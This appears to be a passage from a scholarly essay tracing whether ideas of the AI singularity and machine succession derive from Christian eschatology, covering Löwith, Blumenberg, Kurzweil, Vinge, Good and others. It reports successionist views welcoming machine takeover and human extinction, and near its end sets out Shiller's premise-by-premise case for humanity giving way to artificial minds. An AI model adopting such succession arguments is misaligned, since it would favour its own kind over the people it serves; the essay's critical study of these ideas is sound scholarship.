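Löwith, in *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, a short paper announcing his book, illustrates the change from providence to progress with two French histories of the world. Bishop Bossuet's, of 1681, began with the Creation, traced God's providence and stopped at Charlemagne. Voltaire's, of 1756, began with Charlemagne and replaced God with human will and reason. Yet the idea of progress still implied that history as a whole was heading for fulfilment.

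Löwith contrasts both with the Greeks. The historian Polybius described events leading up to Rome's domination of the world, but he thought constitutions rise and decay in a natural cycle. He admired the Roman general Scipio for reflecting, as Carthage fell, that Rome would one day fall as well. Polybius drew the lesson that people should be moderate in success, and he didn't ask what purpose history served.

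The argument can be set out like this:

1. People can see history as one process with a meaning only if they suppose that it has a goal in the future.
2. The events of history don't show that it has one.
3. Greek and Roman historians supposed no such goal, while Jews and Christians did, because they trusted God's promise.
4. Modern believers in progress also suppose a goal, and they got it from the Jewish and Christian tradition.
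5. So the belief in progress is eschatology in worldly form.
6. Its believers have given up the faith in God that was the only ground for expecting the goal.
7. So the belief is illegitimate.

Step 5 is the historical claim and step 7 is the normative one. They are separate claims, since Schmitt made the same kind of historical claim and reached the opposite verdict. The argument depends on step 6, the claim that believers in progress have found no other ground for their belief.

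Step 6 is plainly false for some beliefs about progress. Someone who expects medicine to keep improving because it has improved for two hundred years has a reason that does not involve God. Step 6 is much more plausible for the belief that all of history is leading to a final fulfilment, since it is hard to imagine what evidence could support that belief.

The historical half is less secure than it looks. Löwith points out that the idea was missing among the Greeks and present among the heirs of Christianity, which suggests that Christianity contributed to it. But the printing press and the telescope also separated Voltaire from Polybius, and they may have contributed too.

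Löwith thought that modern people were an inconsistent mixture of Greek and Christian, and Wallace reports that Löwith's later writings leaned towards the Stoics, who believed in a recurring cosmos. From that point of view, the mistake came long before Voltaire, when Jews and Christians first taught people to look for the meaning of history in its end. So Löwith was not defending Christianity against modern thinkers who took its ideas, though readers often think he was.

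### What would prove a transfer

"Secularization" was a legal word before it was a philosophical one. From 1648 it meant the seizure of church property by worldly rulers, and in 1803 the German princes divided many bishoprics among themselves. Blumenberg took three tests from this legal model. To show that someone has secularized an idea, a scholar would have to show that:

- it is recognizably the same thing before and after;
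- it belonged to Christianity in the first place;
- someone took it from outside, without the owner's consent.

Belief in providence fails the second test, because early Christian writers had taken it from the Stoics. Eschatology passes that test but does not clearly pass the other two.

Christians had very little hope to pass on to believers in progress. The first generation prayed for the end to come soon, but by about 200, according to the North African writer Tertullian, Christians were praying for its delay. Through most of the Middle Ages, they dreaded the Last Judgment. When the end failed to arrive, Christians themselves gradually moved the decisive events into the past, to the death and resurrection of Christ, and settled down to run an institution. Blumenberg calls this secularization *by* eschatology, because the failure of the end to come made Christians worldly.

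The third test seems too strict. Someone who learns an idea from monks does not deprive them of it, as a king does when he seizes their monastery. People can also share ideas willingly. The philologist Hermann Zabel objected that the church had sometimes secularized its own property, so even the legal cases did not all pass the test. The first two tests, together with some evidence of contact, are enough to support the historical claim, and the third is needed only to add an accusation of theft.

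Blumenberg also accused Löwith of substantialism, the assumption that an idea has a substance that stays the same as it passes from one thinker to another. Detlaf rejects the accusation in *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*. Torbidoni (2020) argues that the two men were working at different levels, so each partly failed to address the other's argument.

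### Growth from within and an event from outside

Blumenberg's most quoted objection is that eschatology and the idea of progress differ on where the future comes from. In eschatology, God brings it about through an event that breaks into history from outside and is unlike anything that happened before. A believer in progress expects people to bring it about, and projects forward something already going on, such as the accumulation of knowledge. Expecting the world to end soon can even hinder progress, because it leaves people little reason to start long-term projects such as founding an observatory.

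A good reply in Löwith's defense is that the difference Blumenberg points to is just the change that the theory describes. People who call progress *worldly* eschatology accept that its believers have removed God, and without God the great event has to come from inside the world.

The reply works, but if God, the interruption and the judgment have all gone, and hope was never reliably there, it becomes hard to say what stayed the same. The best remaining candidate is the assumption that history is a single story with a point. Blumenberg agrees that Christianity introduced this assumption but denies that it amounts to an answer.

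### Reoccupation

Blumenberg says that modern thinkers inherited a question. He calls what happened next reoccupation, and it works roughly like this:

1. Christianity gives an account of the whole of history, from the Creation to the Last Judgment.
2. People grow used to having such an account and come to feel that any serious view of the world owes them one.
3. The Christian account loses its credibility, but the expectation remains.
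4. Modern thinkers try to meet the expectation with an idea of their own, and stretch it until it fits.

The idea of progress was originally modest. Seventeenth-century astronomers knew that their figures had improved because they could compare observations made centuries apart. Researchers with a shared method found that they could add to the work of people they would never meet. In France, writers began to deny that ancient literature was a permanent standard of perfection. These developments supported the view that people had got better at certain things and might continue to, but not Comte's law that humanity must pass through three stages, the last of them scientific. Bossuet had explained the whole course of history by divine providence, and Comte tried to explain it by stretching an idea that came from fields like astronomy.

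In a reoccupation, new content takes over an old function. The nineteenth-century anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon, whom Löwith discusses as an example of faith in progress, fits this description well. He rejected the Christian account of providence, which he explained as really the "collective instinct" of society. He wanted people to direct human affairs themselves, and he knew that he was giving them a role Christianity had given to God.

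Blumenberg explains Schmitt's evidence in much the same way. After the Reformation, rival churches made absolute claims inside the same countries. Governments responded by claiming absolute authority for themselves and turning the hostility against other nations. Their power came to resemble God's because they were dealing with a religious conflict, and no one had to convert a doctrine about God into a doctrine about kings.

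Christians had also inherited a question, in their case from Greek philosophy. The New Testament is vague about the "life" it promises, while Greek philosophers had firm views on what perfect happiness must be. Christian writers in the Greek-speaking world felt they had to be just as definite, so they described the promised life as the eternal contemplation of God, which Blumenberg drily calls a philosopher's bliss.

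The main weakness of reoccupation is that it is more flexible than transfer. Blumenberg set stricter tests for his opponents than for himself. A critic with a little ingenuity can find some question that both a modern theory and a religious doctrine answer, but people might have asked that question even if Christianity had never existed. The most useful sign of reoccupation is overstretching. It is reasonable to suspect reoccupation when someone's conclusions go far beyond their evidence and toward an old religious question.

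### Which side the singularity falls on

The singularity is awkward for Blumenberg's contrast, because it is supposed to grow out of history and then break history off. It helps to take the contrast apart:

| | Last Judgment | Progress | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it about? | God | People | People, then machines |
| Does it build up from what is already happening? | No | Yes | Yes |
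| Is what follows more of the same? | No | Yes | No for Vinge, partly for Kurzweil |
| Does history continue? | No | Yes | Yes, but perhaps without us |

The singularity belongs with progress on the first two rows, which Blumenberg cared about most. In all four of Vinge's routes, people and the things they make bring the singularity about. Kurzweil extrapolates a process that he thinks is at work at every moment, which comes close to Blumenberg's definition of progress.

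The break in the third row looks more like eschatology, but in Vinge's version it is mainly a limit on what we can foresee. Developments within history can also be unforeseeable. Nobody in 1400, for example, could have predicted the consequences of electricity. Medieval preachers, by contrast, claimed to know a great deal about what would follow the Last Judgment. Kurzweil is closer to them than Vinge is, because he describes the awakening of the universe in some detail, even though the change he expects is more gradual.

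Löwith's argument therefore fits Kurzweil much better than it fits Vinge. Predicting that something enormous and possibly fatal will happen within thirty years doesn't imply that history has a meaning, but Kurzweil has come close to saying that it does. His substitute for God's promise is the Law of Accelerating Returns, but a trend in computing can't show what the universe is for. Blumenberg would not have defended Kurzweil's view either, because it seems to stretch a modest idea to answer a very large question. VoegelinView's *Modernity and Secularization Pt 1* points out that Blumenberg's defence of modernity doesn't extend to the religion of progress or the worldly eschatologies that come with it.

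Voegelin's charge depends on what people do, so it applies to Verdon and the young Yudkowsky, who both set out to hasten the change, but not to anyone who only forecasts it or wants to slow AI development.

Some historians have treated the modern sense of acceleration as a descendant of the Christian belief that God shortens the last days for the sake of the elect. Blumenberg disagrees, citing a remark by Martin Luther from 1532 that the historian Reinhart Koselleck had quoted. Luther's colleague Melanchthon had allowed the world another four hundred years, and Luther protested that this was too long. Luther wanted the end to come sooner, whereas modern people who want faster progress want more to happen in the time they have, because a research programme may take centuries and a researcher has only a few decades. Blumenberg adds that an earlier plan, to lengthen human life to match, had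 proved impracticable.

Kurzweil has revived that plan. He wants medicine to keep people alive until the singularity, which he expects to come soon enough for them to reach it. This wish is understandable because life is short, and it doesn't need a biblical source. The return of the dead, by contrast, passes Blumenberg's first test fairly well. It is a better starting point for a case for transfer, though that case would still need evidence that someone actually borrowed the idea.

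### Moynihan on AI

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, applies this dispute to AI in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* and sides with Blumenberg. He thinks that Christianity left people with needs it did not satisfy, and that they are tempted to stretch sensible ideas to satisfy them. His example from outside AI is Bertrand Russell, an atheist who wrote mournfully about the eventual death of the universe. Moynihan suggests that people feel cheated of eternity only if part of them still expected it.

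Moynihan finds stretching on both sides of the argument over AI. Some accelerationists claim that the laws of thermodynamics drive the universe towards higher intelligence and that regulation only delays this. Some people who work on AI safety hope that a superintelligence with the right values would settle every serious question for good, which reminds him of the Christian millennium. Others hope to fill the universe with conscious minds. Earlier Christians tended to assume that God had already filled it with life. Astronomers have since found none beyond Earth, and he thinks that a universe full of life, once assumed to exist, has become a goal.

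That last case is a clear example of reoccupation, but others fit the term more loosely. Medieval theologians distinguished what God had chosen to do from everything his unlimited power would allow, and Moynihan compares this with the distinction between a superintelligence that respects human interests and one that doesn't. But anyone who imagines a being of enormous power will soon wonder what restrains it, and people ask the same thing about dictators without drawing on medieval theology.

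Moynihan does not think any of this discredits the fear of AI. He says the dangers are real, and that this is a reason to be careful about distortions in how people describe them. He also admits that he may have stretched his own ideas in the conclusion of a book he published in 2020.

His argument against a final state is less convincing. He says history will go on as long as there are rational beings to revise their opinions. Yet a superintelligence might permanently stop anyone from changing a set of values, so that rational beings would survive but the revising would end. Such a final state would be bad, but it is not obviously impossible, and people can fear it without believing in the millennium.

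### Where welcomed extinction falls

That 2020 book was a history of the idea of human extinction, which Moynihan considers modern and quite different from apocalypse. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, so that wrongs are righted and events turn out to have had a point. Extinction ends that order, because the beings who cared about right and wrong disappear while the universe goes on. This separates an ordinary warning about AI from the Book of Revelation, since someone who fears that a machine will kill everyone expects no such completion.

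Successionists are harder to classify, because they accept human extinction and still expect the story to end well. Much depends on the heirs they have in mind. If the machines felt and valued nothing, their takeover would be extinction in Moynihan's sense, even if people had welcomed it. This is why the conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?*, such as consciousness and curiosity, matter so much.

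If the heirs do meet those conditions, moral order would survive the human species without being completed. Successors who went on caring about things, disagreeing and changing their minds would continue history much as children do. Faggella's picture of a flame passing from one torch to another is closer to this kind of continuation than to an apocalypse.

Verdon's version is more apocalyptic, since he has faith that the universe itself is driving towards intelligence, whereas the universe in Moynihan's account of extinction is indifferent to minds. Unlike a religious apocalypse, though, Verdon's version gives nothing to the humans who make way for the successors he envisions, and it rights no past wrongs.

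The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, however, welcomed something of the kind. He came to believe that all of evolution was an ascent towards greater intelligence. Moynihan quotes him as saying that its completion would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Teilhard compared the being that would replace us to a tumour that grows out of humanity and pushes it aside.

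Moynihan traces this to an old belief that perfection requires death. He notes that the Greek words for "perfect", "end" and "die" are related, that Neoplatonists thought perfect unity would dissolve what makes us separate individuals, and that some medieval mystics longed for this. The related words are weak evidence, since English speakers also call both a painting and a ruined career "finished". The mystics are a better parallel, but they expected to reach God by losing themselves, while the researcher on the hotel balcony expects to lose himself so that something else can be perfect.

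Blumenberg objected to final goals, whether Christian or modern, on moral grounds. He argued that someone who claims to know the goal of history can feel entitled to use everyone else as a means to it. He thought belief in endless progress was safer, because no generation could then claim that all the others had existed to serve it. This looks too optimistic, because successionists who expect intelligence to grow without limit have no final state in view and still regard humanity as a stage in that growth.

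## Where the ideas of the singularity and the machine successor came from

Geraci says Apocalyptic AI borrows directly from Judaism and Christianity. To meet anything like Blumenberg's standard of proof, a historian has to find out who read whom and whether the reading influenced their ideas.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence for a religious origin can reach one of three grades:

- Likeness: the modern idea and the religious one have similar content.
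- Influence: citations, letters or biographies show that the later writer knew the earlier idea and used it.
- Dependence: the modern idea would not have arisen without the religious one.

Similarities between ideas are easy to find and prove little about whether one came from the other. Egyptian and Mexican pyramids look alike, though their builders never met. Evidence of influence also proves less than it seems to, because an idea might have spread without the person who passed it on. Many astronomers learned from Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, that the universe expands, but Alexander Friedmann had already found expanding solutions to Einstein's equations in 1922, five years before Lemaître published.

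We can't observe whether the ideas of the singularity and the machine successor depend on Christianity, because we can't rerun history without it. But dependence becomes doubtful when someone reaches one of these ideas without the religious source, or when someone can argue for it from nonreligious premises.

Requiring proof that a writer read a religious source is too strict when the idea is widely known. People who grow up in Europe or America know that Christians expect the dead to rise, even if they have never read the Bible, and they don't cite a source for it. A missing citation is therefore weaker evidence against influence for a famous idea like the resurrection than for an obscure one like Joachim's three ages.

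### From the monasteries to the AI laboratory

Noble, a historian at York University in Toronto, traces the longest religious ancestry for AI in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He starts with a change in how monks thought about work. Early Christian thinkers had mostly thought that useful arts such as weaving and metalwork helped people survive in a fallen world but had no bearing on salvation. In the ninth century the Irish philosopher John Scotus Eriugena taught that these arts were part of humanity's original endowment, so practising them might help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost.

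The Kirkus review of Noble's *The Religion of Technology* identifies two early impulses in his account, the conviction that the end is near and the belief that growing knowledge restores what humans lost in Eden. Columbus had both, since he thought his voyages were helping to bring on the last days and took the Orinoco for a river that flowed out of paradise. Noble can show that religion influenced people like Columbus and Francis Bacon, because they wrote down their religious reasons.

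Noble's argument is harder to make in his chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind". The people he discusses include George Boole, Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and Moravec, according to The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*. Boole, whose algebra of logic underlies digital circuits, was religious, but Turing was not. Turing wrote in 1950 that people who built thinking machines would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates", but he was answering theologians who thought such machines impossible, and he said in the same passage that theological arguments did not much impress him.

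Noble also reports that three pioneers of computing, John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Minsky, believed they were descended from Rabbi Loew of Prague, who in legend made a living man out of clay. A family story like that might make a boy curious about artificial minds, but it has nothing to do with the end of the world.

A critic on Metanexus, a site about science and religion, thinks Noble has cause and effect backwards. In *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*, he suspects that people wanted technology anyway and then justified it in whatever terms their culture supplied. In a Christian culture, anyone who proposed a new machine had to show that true religion supported it or risk being accused of worldliness or magic.

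This objection is strong against the claim that technology depended on religious doctrine, since Chinese inventors developed paper, printing and gunpowder without any doctrine about Adam. It is weaker against the claim that doctrine influenced technology, because a justification can also affect what people do next, for instance by attracting patrons. Noble's medieval and early modern chapters probably establish influence. For AI, he mainly shows that some researchers talked about immortality and resurrection, which establishes only a likeness between their ideas and religious ones.

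Other scholars have proposed different religious sources. In the journal *Cosmos and History*, *The Singularity* connects Kurzweil, by way of Luther and Hegel, with theosis, the Christian teaching that humans can become godlike. It says that posthumanists draw on this tradition "wittingly or unwittingly", leaving open whether any of them had heard of it. Schovanec (2019) compares Kurzweil with Jewish philosophy on immortality, history and the figure of the prophet, using Max Weber's study of Protestants and capitalism as a model. Kurzweil's parents were Jewish refugees from Vienna, so some contact with Jewish philosophy is plausible. But Luther, Hegel and Jewish philosophy can't all be the main source, and comparing the content of the ideas doesn't show which one is.

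### Fedorov and the duty to raise the dead

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, thought the living had a duty to physically resurrect their ancestors. Scientists would gather the scattered particles of each body and put them back together. The earth could not hold everyone who had ever lived, so people would have to settle other planets. Admirers published his papers after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, and later writers grouped him with the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and others as the Russian cosmists.

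Fedorov's plan clearly depended on Christianity. He took the idea of resurrection from the creed and gave engineers the task of carrying it out. He thus turned a doctrine into a research programme, which is the change Geraci describes.

A link from Fedorov to the Americans is missing. The first book of his writings in English appeared in 1990, two years after *Mind Children*, and there is no sign that Moravec knew of him. Later transhumanists have claimed Fedorov as an ancestor, and Ben Goertzel, who has chaired the main transhumanist association, called a 2010 book *A Cosmist Manifesto*. But these later claims do not show that Fedorov influenced the earlier American writers.

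Even in Russia, the influence has come from America. In 2011 the internet billionaire Dmitry Itskov launched the 2045 Initiative, which aims to transfer a human personality into a computer by 2045. In *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* (2021), Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, describes the project as strongly influenced by Kurzweil and says its stages are called avatars, after Hindu mythology.

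### Tipler's Omega Point

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, is the one major figure who says outright that his theory is both physics and theology. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he argued roughly as follows:

1. The universe will stop expanding and collapse.
2. Life will by then have spread through the universe and moved into computers, since flesh could not survive the heat.
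3. An uneven collapse supplies more and more energy, so the computers can run faster and faster and perform infinitely many operations before the end.
4. Beings inside them will therefore experience endless time.
5. With unlimited capacity, the computers can simulate every possible person, including everyone who has ever died.

Tipler calls the final state the Omega Point and identifies it with God. The name comes from Teilhard de Chardin, whom Ćirković, in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, calls a strong inspiration for the theory. Teilhard clearly influenced Tipler, but the calculation can be separated from the theology. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson had asked whether life could go on thinking forever in an expanding universe, and had tried to answer the question without invoking God.

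Ćirković finds the quasi-religious language of Tipler's theory sometimes appropriate but mostly "just funny or absurd". In 1998 astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes the collapse in the theory's first step unlikely.

Tipler can't have given Moravec the idea of uploading, since Moravec had published a sketch of his ideas in a science fiction magazine in 1979. But Tipler may have influenced the cosmic part of the story. In 1986 he and the cosmologist John Barrow published *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, which discusses Teilhard and the far future of life, and Moravec appears to have taken up some of its ideas in *Mind Children*. Kurzweil describes a similar final state, in which the universe wakes up. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) mention a direct link between Teilhard and the singularitarians as a possibility, which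 seems right.

### What Moravec and Kurzweil had read

In *Mind Children*, Moravec named the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith as an important source for his idea of machine succession. Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first living things were clay crystals, which slowly acquired carbon-based molecules as useful parts, until the molecules could reproduce without the clay and took over. He called this a genetic takeover. Moravec thought it was about to happen again, with machines displacing DNA. The book's preface, which Krüger quotes at length, begins with genes in an "arms race" that have "finally outsmarted themselves".

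Moravec also used religious words. He called the future world "supernatural" as well as "postbiological", and he called uploading "transmigration", the old term for a soul's passage from one body to another. That belief is associated with Hindus, Buddhists and some ancient Greeks much more than with Christians, so the word doesn't support Geraci's thesis, and Moravec may simply have liked how it sounded.

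Kurzweil has described growing up in a Unitarian church where the children spent six months on one religion, attending its services and reading its books, before moving to the next. So he knew a good deal about what various religions promise. Krüger points out that Kurzweil, like the American Universalists in their creed of 1803, offers salvation to everyone, not just those who deserve it. But Krüger warns against making much of this, because other advocates of the singularity who were not Unitarians reached the same conclusion.

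The sources Kurzweil cites for the singularity are secular. He and Vinge both name von Neumann and the British mathematician Irving John Good as its originators. Kurzweil studied at MIT under Minsky, who thought of human beings as information-processing machines, and he generalized his law of progress from the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation about computer chips. But writers can choose citations that flatter them, and a futurist would much rather credit von Neumann than religious teaching.

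The philosopher Diane Proudfoot has found a smaller parallel, which Krüger repeats. Kurzweil says the singularity is like the sun, which it is better to "squint at", and Anselm of Canterbury wrote in the eleventh century that the light in which God dwells was too bright for the eye of his soul. This is very poor evidence of influence, since anyone who has looked at the sun could have thought of the comparison.

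### Butler, Adams and Bernal

In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, read Darwin and wrote a letter to a Christchurch newspaper titled "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, that people already bred and tended them, and that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that humans would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler concluded, perhaps not quite seriously, that people should destroy every machine at once. He developed the idea in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

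Samuel Butler is the best evidence that the idea of machine succession did not need a religious source. He reached it within four years of *On the Origin of Species* by applying Darwin's theory to steam engines. He was, however, a clergyman's son who had refused to be ordained, and his prediction that "sin, shame, and sorrow will have no place" among the machines sounds a lot like heaven. His argument does not depend on that prediction.

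Butler directly influenced Turing, who listed *Erewhon* among the references of his 1950 paper on thinking machines. In a talk the following year, Turing said that we should expect machines to take control eventually, in the way Butler described.

Henry Adams, an American historian, came closer to the idea of the singularity. In 1904 he derived a "law of acceleration" from the world's coal output, which had doubled about every ten years, and he later extended the law to thought. In 1909 he supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about 4, so thought would reach its limit around 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted a century longer, the limit would move to about 2025.

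Fisher and Severini call Adams an overlooked forerunner. He generalized from coal to the whole of history, much as Kurzweil did from computer chips, but nothing suggests that Vinge or Kurzweil got the idea from him. If resemblance doesn't prove that the singularity came from Adams, it doesn't prove a Christian origin either. Adams also made a religious comparison of his own, writing that he began to feel the great dynamos at the Paris exhibition of 1900 as a moral force, much as early Christians felt the cross.

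In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined brains living in cylinders, connected to artificial senses and eventually to one another. People changed in this way would leave for space, and the rest might remain on earth as if in a zoo. Bernal was a Marxist who had been an intensely devout Catholic as a boy. His title names the three traditional enemies of the soul, which he used as headings for the obstacles of nature, the body and human psychology. A biographer might connect the book to his Catholic childhood, but the plan for the brains came from physiology.

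Ćirković writes that Bernal and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane inspired many scientists who study the far future, notably Dyson. Ćirković also names the novelists H. G. Wells and Olaf Stapledon as influences on these early thinkers. Wells is a plausible influence, but Stapledon's *Last and First Men* came out after Bernal's book and can't have influenced it.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to a private conversation between two mathematicians, von Neumann and his friend Stanisław Ulam. In a long obituary of von Neumann published in 1958, Ulam recalled their discussing the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The recollection is one sentence, written from memory, and it doesn't mention intelligent machines. To a mathematician,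 a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by going to infinity.

Good supplied the machines in 1965. His argument is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

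The argument may fail, for instance if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, but it has no religious premise, explicit or hidden.

Good opened the essay by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. In 1962 he had imagined Soviet and American machines merging into a world government that would keep the peace, under the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!" That is closer to Isaiah's prophecy of swords beaten into ploughshares, though people during the Cold War had more immediate reasons to want peace. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War and may have learned of Butler's idea from him.

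In 1983 Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence with the centre of a black hole. His 1993 paper cited both Good and Ulam, and noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. The idea of the singularity can therefore be traced through secular sources, from Ulam's obituary of von Neumann through Good and Vinge to Kurzweil, and no religious chain for the same idea is nearly as complete.

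### How historians divide the credit

Krüger is sceptical of accounts that trace these ideas to a single origin. He separates transhumanists, who want to improve human beings, from the "technological posthumanists" Moravec, Minsky, Tipler and Kurzweil, who think machines will carry evolution forward. The two groups began separately. At a transhumanist congress he attended in London in 2000, nobody he talked to had heard of Kurzweil (Krüger (2019), in *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*).

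On Krüger's account, the posthumanists combined several older ideas. Materialist readers of Descartes came to think that what makes us human is the brain's processing of information. Nineteenth-century writers added evolution and eugenics to the Enlightenment idea of endless progress. Perez and van Rijn (2022) explain in their review, *Oliver Krüger, Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, that together these ideas made it possible to count machines as human and plausible that they would replace us. The religious element came from Teilhard and the hope of saving the universe. Krüger still declines to call posthumanism a religion, partly because posthumanists' beliefs differ so much.

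Krüger finds the idea of acceleration in both secular and Christian thought. Edward Gibbon, a critic of the church, wrote in the eighteenth century that human progress had been "infinitely slow in the beginning" and then went faster and faster. The German scholar Ernst Benz, whom Krüger cites, thought the idea came from Christians who expected salvation soon. Krüger adds an American source, the frontier, which Puritans in Massachusetts saw as the edge of the moral world. By 1945 the metaphor no longer depended on Puritan belief, and Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, applied it to scientific research in his report *Science, the Endless Frontier*.

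The frontier metaphor fits Kurzweil's idea of intelligence spreading through the universe quite well, but it fits Vinge's singularity poorly, because settlers crossed the frontier, while Vinge describes a boundary that people can't see past.

In eighteenth-century Britain, religious and secular ideas of progress were often inseparable. Joseph Priestley, a minister who discovered oxygen, believed that scientific progress was God's plan for humanity. It makes little sense to ask whether someone like Priestley passed on a secular idea or a religious one. This is a serious difficulty for both Löwith and Blumenberg, who assumed that progress and providence could be told apart.

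The transhumanist sociologist James Hughes gives religion an earlier but smaller role. In *The politics of transhumanism and the techno‐millennial imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012), he argues that the wish to transform the body and society is ancient and found in many cultures. In his account, people could express this wish only through religion, magic and spiritual practices before the Enlightenment. Afterwards they could also pursue it through science, and the spiritual and scientific movements have sometimes mixed and often fought. He starts in 1626, the date of Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a story about an island of scientists who prolong life and create new species.

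If Hughes is right, uploading and the resurrection both come from a common wish for a longer life, and neither idea came from the other. Buddhist texts support him, since one of them foretells a future kingdom where people live for 80,000 years. But a wish this general explains very little, because almost everyone has it and hardly anyone has concluded from it that the universe will become conscious.

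Hughes and Bostrom have also written histories that trace transhumanism to thinkers such as Condorcet, Haldane and Bernal. Krüger objects that these histories offer little evidence of influence and tend to overlook Teilhard. He has a point. Bernal did influence Dyson, but listing admired predecessors doesn't show that a movement learned from them. Secular historians have to meet the same standard of evidence as Geraci.

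### Galton and the "intelligence age"

Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion at the University of Wisconsin, draws a different comparison, with eugenics, in a 2026 essay for The Immanent Frame, an online forum on religion and secularity. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He meant that science should take over religion's authority to guide people in both government and marriage.

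Van Geuns sees the same pattern in Altman's announcement of an "intelligence age". Galton thought religion had brought humanity as far as it could and science would now take the lead, much as Altman says earlier generations built "scaffolding" and AI will carry on from there. Both claims depend on presenting the past as an unfinished version of what replaces it. Van Geuns thinks the handover to AI is more literal, because companies train their models on what people have written and then sell access to the result.

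This is a similarity of form, and van Geuns doesn't claim that Altman got it from Galton. She criticizes Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics of the AI industry, for tracing the industry's ideologies back to eugenics and inferring from this that its promised utopia will end in similar horrors. Van Geuns replies that eugenics was ordinary science in its day and that statistics grew up alongside it, so the connection is too widespread to single anyone out. Galton's link to transhumanism is better documented, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized that word, was a committed eugenicist, but this isn't evidence of where the idea of the singularity came from.

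Galton also complicates the idea of secularized religion, because he wanted a theory that came from breeding and heredity to have the influence over people that religion had. He was not a believer who had unknowingly kept a doctrine.

### Three ideas with different ancestries

The record looks quite different when we treat uploading, the singularity, succession, and the two hopes that Moravec and Kurzweil attached to them as separate ideas.

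| Idea | Likeness to Jewish or Christian teaching | Known religious influence | Dependence on religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading the living | Moderate | Little | Unlikely |
| Bringing back the dead | Strong | Clear in Fedorov and Tipler, not in Moravec | Possible |
| The singularity as an event | Weak | None in Good's argument | Very unlikely |
| A universe that wakes up | Strong | Probable, through Teilhard and Tipler | Possible |
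| Machine successors | Weak | Little | Very unlikely |

The idea of uploading has a secular source that critics tend to overlook. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote that people are "not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves", and he discussed whether one could in principle send a person by telegraph. Moravec's idea of Pattern Identity is nearly the same, including the matter transmitter. He added only a computer powerful enough to receive the pattern.

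The return of the dead remains the strongest evidence for Geraci's view. The doctrine of resurrection is so well known that it could have influenced Moravec without appearing in his references. But someone who already believes that a person is a pattern, and who has lost somebody, needs only one more step to hope that a machine might recover the pattern. Kurzweil was 22 when his father died, and he has kept boxes of his father's papers in the hope of recreating him. Grief may be enough to explain that hope, although it is hard to say whether a grieving son would have thought of it in a culture with no doctrine of resurrection.

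Religion is relevant mostly to what Kurzweil added to the idea of the singularity. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on religion, and it does not imply Kurzweil's further claim that the universe will awaken. The people who described something like this awakening before Kurzweil included a Jesuit and a physicist who wrote about God.

The idea of machine successors comes from Darwin, through Butler and later Moravec. The source of the approval for them is harder to trace. Butler called for war on the machines, and natural selection gives no reason to approve of what survives, since it favours whatever leaves more descendants, including parasites. Anyone who thinks our replacement would be an improvement has to assume that evolution tends towards good outcomes. Priestley and Teilhard could explain why they believed this about history, because they thought God was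 directing it.

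## The arguments for welcoming AI successors, premise by premise

Someone can approve of machine successors without thinking that evolution tends towards good outcomes. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that evolution shaped human bodies for survival, not well-being, so a good designer could do better. Moravec, Faggella, Sutton and Verdon reach similar conclusions by different arguments, and an objection that defeats one argument may not apply to the others.

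### Better lives at a small cost

Shiller's argument goes roughly like this:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy, so these creatures could have much better lives than ours.
3. Resources are finite, and artificial creatures could make better use of them.
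4. If a comparatively small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out at a low cost to the people then alive.
6. So once such creatures are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

In the future Shiller argues for, people would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He rules out force and suicide. He says this would be "the good and decent thing", but not that it is a duty or that anyone should stop people from having children.

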